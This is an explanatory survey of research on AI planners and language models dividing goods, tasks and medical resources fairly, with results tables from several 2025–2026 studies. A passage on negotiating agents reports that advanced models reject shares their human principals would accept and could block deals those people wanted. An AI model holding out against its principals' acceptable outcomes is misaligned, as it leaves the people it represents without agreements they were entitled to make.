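The researchers tested the planner and three fixed rules on 40 groups each, for up to 40 rounds. The Gini index is 0 when everyone takes home the same amount and approaches 1 when one person takes everything.

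| How the pool is shared | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| A mixture of these two rules | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| By the trained planner | 65% | 55% | Just over 0.2 |

The planner's total was about 150% higher than that of the proportional rule, the best fixed rule. Two rules produced more equal earnings (a lower Gini index), mainly because nobody earned much under them.

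Equal sharing failed because people could keep everything and still receive a full share in the next round. Under the proportional rule, anyone who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on, so often only one player was left. The AI planner also cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled.

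A planner that maximises a total can therefore treat people roughly equally if that total depends on keeping them all involved. This planner had a reason to readmit people because they might contribute later, but it would have had no such reason to help someone who could never contribute, such as a person too ill to work.

A later experiment supports this reading. The researchers had written a simple rule that imitated the planner, mixing equal and proportional shares, with the weight on equal shares set by:

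weight on equal shares = (units in the pool / 200)²²

A simple rule gives everyone the same amount when the pool is full. The weight on equal shares falls to 32% when the pool holds 190 units and to below 1% at 160. This rule matched the first planner's total and produced less inequality. The researchers then trained a new planner on more data. When greater equality no longer raised the total, this planner favored the total, achieving a higher one than the simple rule but with more inequality.

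Players still preferred the simple rule to the trained planners. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and wanted to play with it again. This may be partly because the researchers had explained the rule to them.

Training is easier when the planner is given everyone's values and nobody responds to its choices. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) presents a neural network that divides indivisible goods. On average, it reaches about 97% of the maximum Nash welfare (the product of people's utilities) and 96% of the maximum total utility. In these tests, its total utility never fell below 90% of the maximum. Envy-cycle elimination, the method described earlier that gives each good to someone nobody envies, fell as low as 51%.

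### What do language models do when asked to be fair?

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro how much each person valued each good and asked for a fair division. Newer models have since superseded all three. For comparison, the researchers divided the same goods by maximising Nash welfare.

| Planner | EF1 | Envy-free | Maximin share | Total utility |
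|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 13% | 33% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 15% | 35% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 8% | 18% | 94% |
| Nash rule | 100% | 67% | 99% | 86% |

These figures are average scores, not the share of divisions that passed each test. An EF1 score of 35% means that someone values their own share at only 35% of what another person's share would be worth to them after removing its best good. The last column shows total utility as a percentage of the highest possible total. The models scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the Nash rule on this measure, but their divisions produced far more envy.

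In a typical problem, five people shared 15 goods, and one person's values might add up to 450 while another's added up to 1,050. A person with a high total tends to value most of the goods more than anyone else does, so a planner that maximises total utility gives that person most of them. As the researchers made people's totals more unequal, the models' EF1 scores fell quickly while total utility stayed high.

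The models were much fairer on 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. Spliddit has each person divide 1,000 points among the goods, so everyone's values add up to the same total. Equal totals explain only part of the improvement, because the models did worse on artificial problems that also had them.

Cookson and colleagues also varied the prompt:

- **Setting:** It made little difference whether the goods were heirlooms for siblings, machines for teams or unnamed objects.
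- **Layout:** Listing everyone's values for one good at a time, instead of one person's values for every good, slightly raised total utility for Claude and Gemini.
- **A definition of EF1:** The models produced less envy when the prompt defined EF1 and asked for it, but their scores still fell as people's totals became more unequal.
- **A mathematical problem:** When the prompt asked for the same property without mentioning fairness or goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stopped falling. Claude still favoured total utility.

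Cookson and colleagues conclude that the word "fair" leads models to mix the requested standard with their own ideas about fairness. Another possible explanation is that the models chose divisions that were easier to calculate, since the prompt told them to give the final division without any reasoning. A model can maximise the sum by finding the highest number for each good, whereas checking a division among five people for EF1 takes 20 comparisons between shares. But the mathematical version was no easier to calculate, so difficulty alone can't explain why two of the models did better on it.

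### Do language models divide things the way people do?

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared the same three models, along with Llama 3 70B, with people who had answered a questionnaire in an earlier study. In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money, and value the goods as follows:

| Person | First good | Second good | Third good |
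|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets the first good, the second person gets the second good and the money, and the third person gets the third good, everyone has a utility of 45. Of the human respondents, 55.1% proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did.

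The equal division leaves some envy, because the third person values the first good at 50. Giving her the money instead removes that envy and results in utilities of 45, 40 and 50, but only 12.7% of people chose this. Gemini chose it in 4% of its answers and the other models never did. Both divisions give a total utility of 135. The highest possible total is 140, which requires giving the third person two goods and leaving the first person with nothing except perhaps the money.

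In another problem, 32.6% of people chose a perfectly equal division, which was their most common answer. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Telling the models to care about inequality didn't help much. Even GPT-4o, which responded best, then minimised inequality in only about 17% of its answers.

However, some of the models chose differently when Hosseini and Khanna gave them a short list of divisions to choose from. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still rarely picked it. A developer who tested GPT-4o only by asking it to choose between ready-made plans would therefore be misled about the plans it would propose.

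The models' explanations suggest why. They often described handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, a method that can easily miss a division that makes everyone equal. They also made mistakes when comparing values and applying definitions of fairness.

Hosseini and Khanna found less envy than Cookson and colleagues did. Of Claude's divisions, 51.1% were envy-free, compared with 43.8% of people's. But Hosseini and Khanna's problems had at most six goods, and planners could throw goods away. Claude often gave each person their favourite good and discarded the rest, which avoids envy whenever everyone has a different favourite. Planners can't do this when there are 15 goods and every good must go to somebody.

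People's preference for equal utilities doesn't prove that a planner should aim for them. The questionnaire gave everyone's values on what looked like a common scale, which made equality easy to see. A real planner would first have to establish that a value of 45 means the same for one person as for another.

### A benchmark that counts tasks

In the simulated community that Shi and colleagues built, a language model hands out tasks to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. There are 63 sequences of 50 tasks each. The benchmark's score multiplies equality by efficiency:

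score = (1 − Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient gets) × (tasks solved / cost)

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and some simple rules.

| Planner | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose from the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
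| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Only five of the 20 models scored higher than random choice: DeepSeek-V3-0324, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2, Hunyuan-TurboS and Claude Sonnet 4. The first two rules in the table beat all 20 models, but a third rule, which chose from the six most efficient recipients, did worse than every model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

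GPT-5-High's equality score is about what a planner would get by dividing all the tasks equally among five recipients and giving the other seven nothing. The models gave up a lot of equality for fairly little output. The most efficient one reached only 69.5, compared with 122.2 for the efficiency rule. A good utilitarian planner would have come much closer to the rule's result, although Shi and colleagues describe most of the models as utilitarian.

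One reason is that some of the most highly rated chatbots judged recipients by their initial ratings and gave too little weight to their later performance. The models were also given only the three most recent rounds, while the simple rules used the whole record. A planner with a full tally of the tasks might have scored better.

The models' priorities were also easy to shift. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equality, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised the average equality score of ten models by 0.08 and lowered their efficiency by 6 to 7 points.

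The benchmark counts each task as a benefit and does not account for what recipients want. If Ana wanted two shifts a week and Ben wanted six, a planner that gave them four each would get a perfect score for equality, even though both would prefer a different division. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how well a model serves people with different goals.

### Medical decisions by newer models

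Two studies from August 2026 found that language models don't always favour the highest total benefit. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 cases, each with a choice between two medically defensible actions. All 11 put justice ahead of the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm and the patient's own wishes. They mostly treated justice as distributing resources equally, even when one patient's need was greater.

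The type of question may explain the different result. Cookson and colleagues gave models a table of numbers, which makes it natural to add them up. The medical cases are short stories without totals, and the models may have drawn on what they had learned about medical ethics. A planner's apparent values can therefore depend on whether people's needs are presented as figures or as descriptions.

The models favoured justice most when a committee made the decision. They gave more weight to the patient's benefit when clinicians decided, and to the patient's wishes when the patient did. Zhao and colleagues worry that such models could reinforce the priorities of whichever institution uses them. But the researchers identified the decision-maker from each finished story and didn't change it while keeping the rest of the story the same, so cases with committees may have differed in other ways too.

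Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. People and models gave almost the same average rating of that patient's responsibility for the behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5). But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models generally chose a random draw and said that it would be unfair to hold the behaviour against the patient. Letting the models reason for longer brought most of them closer to people's views on responsibility, but if anything it made them more likely to choose a random draw.

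The random draw gives the less popular patient an equal chance, which Diamond's argument for tossing a coin supports, whereas a planner that copied the majority would give that patient none. But the models give nearly the same answer to a contested moral question every time, which is troubling because a hospital that used one would adopt that answer without having chosen it.

### Would an AI agent accept a fair share?

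People may also use AI agents to negotiate for them, so it matters which divisions an agent would accept. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models the role of one of four pirates dividing ten items. Each model saw its own share and said whether it was acceptable, or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same choices.

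The models were stricter than people, who accepted about half of the shares that met only a weaker fairness test, such as EF1 or the maximin share. The most advanced models almost never accepted such shares. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, gave the same answer as people 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model with 14 billion parameters.

The models accepted more than 80% of the swaps that would leave neither side worse off, while people accepted fewer than half. But some people also accepted swaps that hurt them but helped another pirate, which most of the models never did.

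When goods are indivisible, an envy-free division may not exist, and agents that each insisted on an envy-free share would then never agree. Han and colleagues warn that such agents could block deals that the people they represent would have accepted.

### Can two agents reach a fairer division by arguing?

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (April 2026), Chaki, Gourru and Velcin had pairs of AI agents debate how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and operations among eight patients. The models were LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both since superseded. One agent in each pair received documents about an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's. The other either had no special instructions or was told to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need. Each of the 600 debates lasted three rounds.

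The researchers measured the share of each patient's needs that a division met. When the first agent followed Rawls and its opponent had no special instructions, the worst-off patient had 67% of their needs met under the first agent's final division and 37% under its opponent's. Against a biased opponent, these figures fell to 59% and 6%.

Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can produce a fairer result than either agent would reach alone, and that fairness should therefore be judged for the whole system. Their main results only weakly support this. They report a separate final division for each agent, so a hospital would still have to choose between them, and the choice would matter a great deal. Debate may have moderated the biased agent, but it also made the well-instructed agent less fair, lowering that agent's own score for the worst-off patient under all five theories with published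 results.

The agents didn't reliably follow the theories they were given. The agent given Rawls's theory did less for the worst-off patient than the agent told to prioritize disadvantaged people, whose division met 74% of that patient's needs. The agent told to be utilitarian also achieved a lower expected survival score than the one told to prioritize the disadvantaged.

The measure is crude because it counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource. A patient who needs 20 hours of nursing and gets one hour counts the same as a patient who gets all 20.

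### Using a language model to write the rule

A language model can also help design an allocation rule without making the allocations itself. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) applies this to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. Established proportional rules are designed to give each group of voters its fair share of influence. The rules the models wrote were about as fair as these and achieved higher total welfare. They also worked well in larger elections than those used to develop them.

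People can read a written rule before it affects them and check afterwards that the planner followed it. Players in the shared-pool game preferred a rule that someone could explain to them, even when a trained planner would have earned them more.

Cookson and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a language model would turn what people say about their circumstances into values, and an established algorithm would then divide the goods. For instance, the model could assign a printer a low value for someone without ink. The model could still get someone's values wrong, but that person could check and correct them before the algorithm used them.
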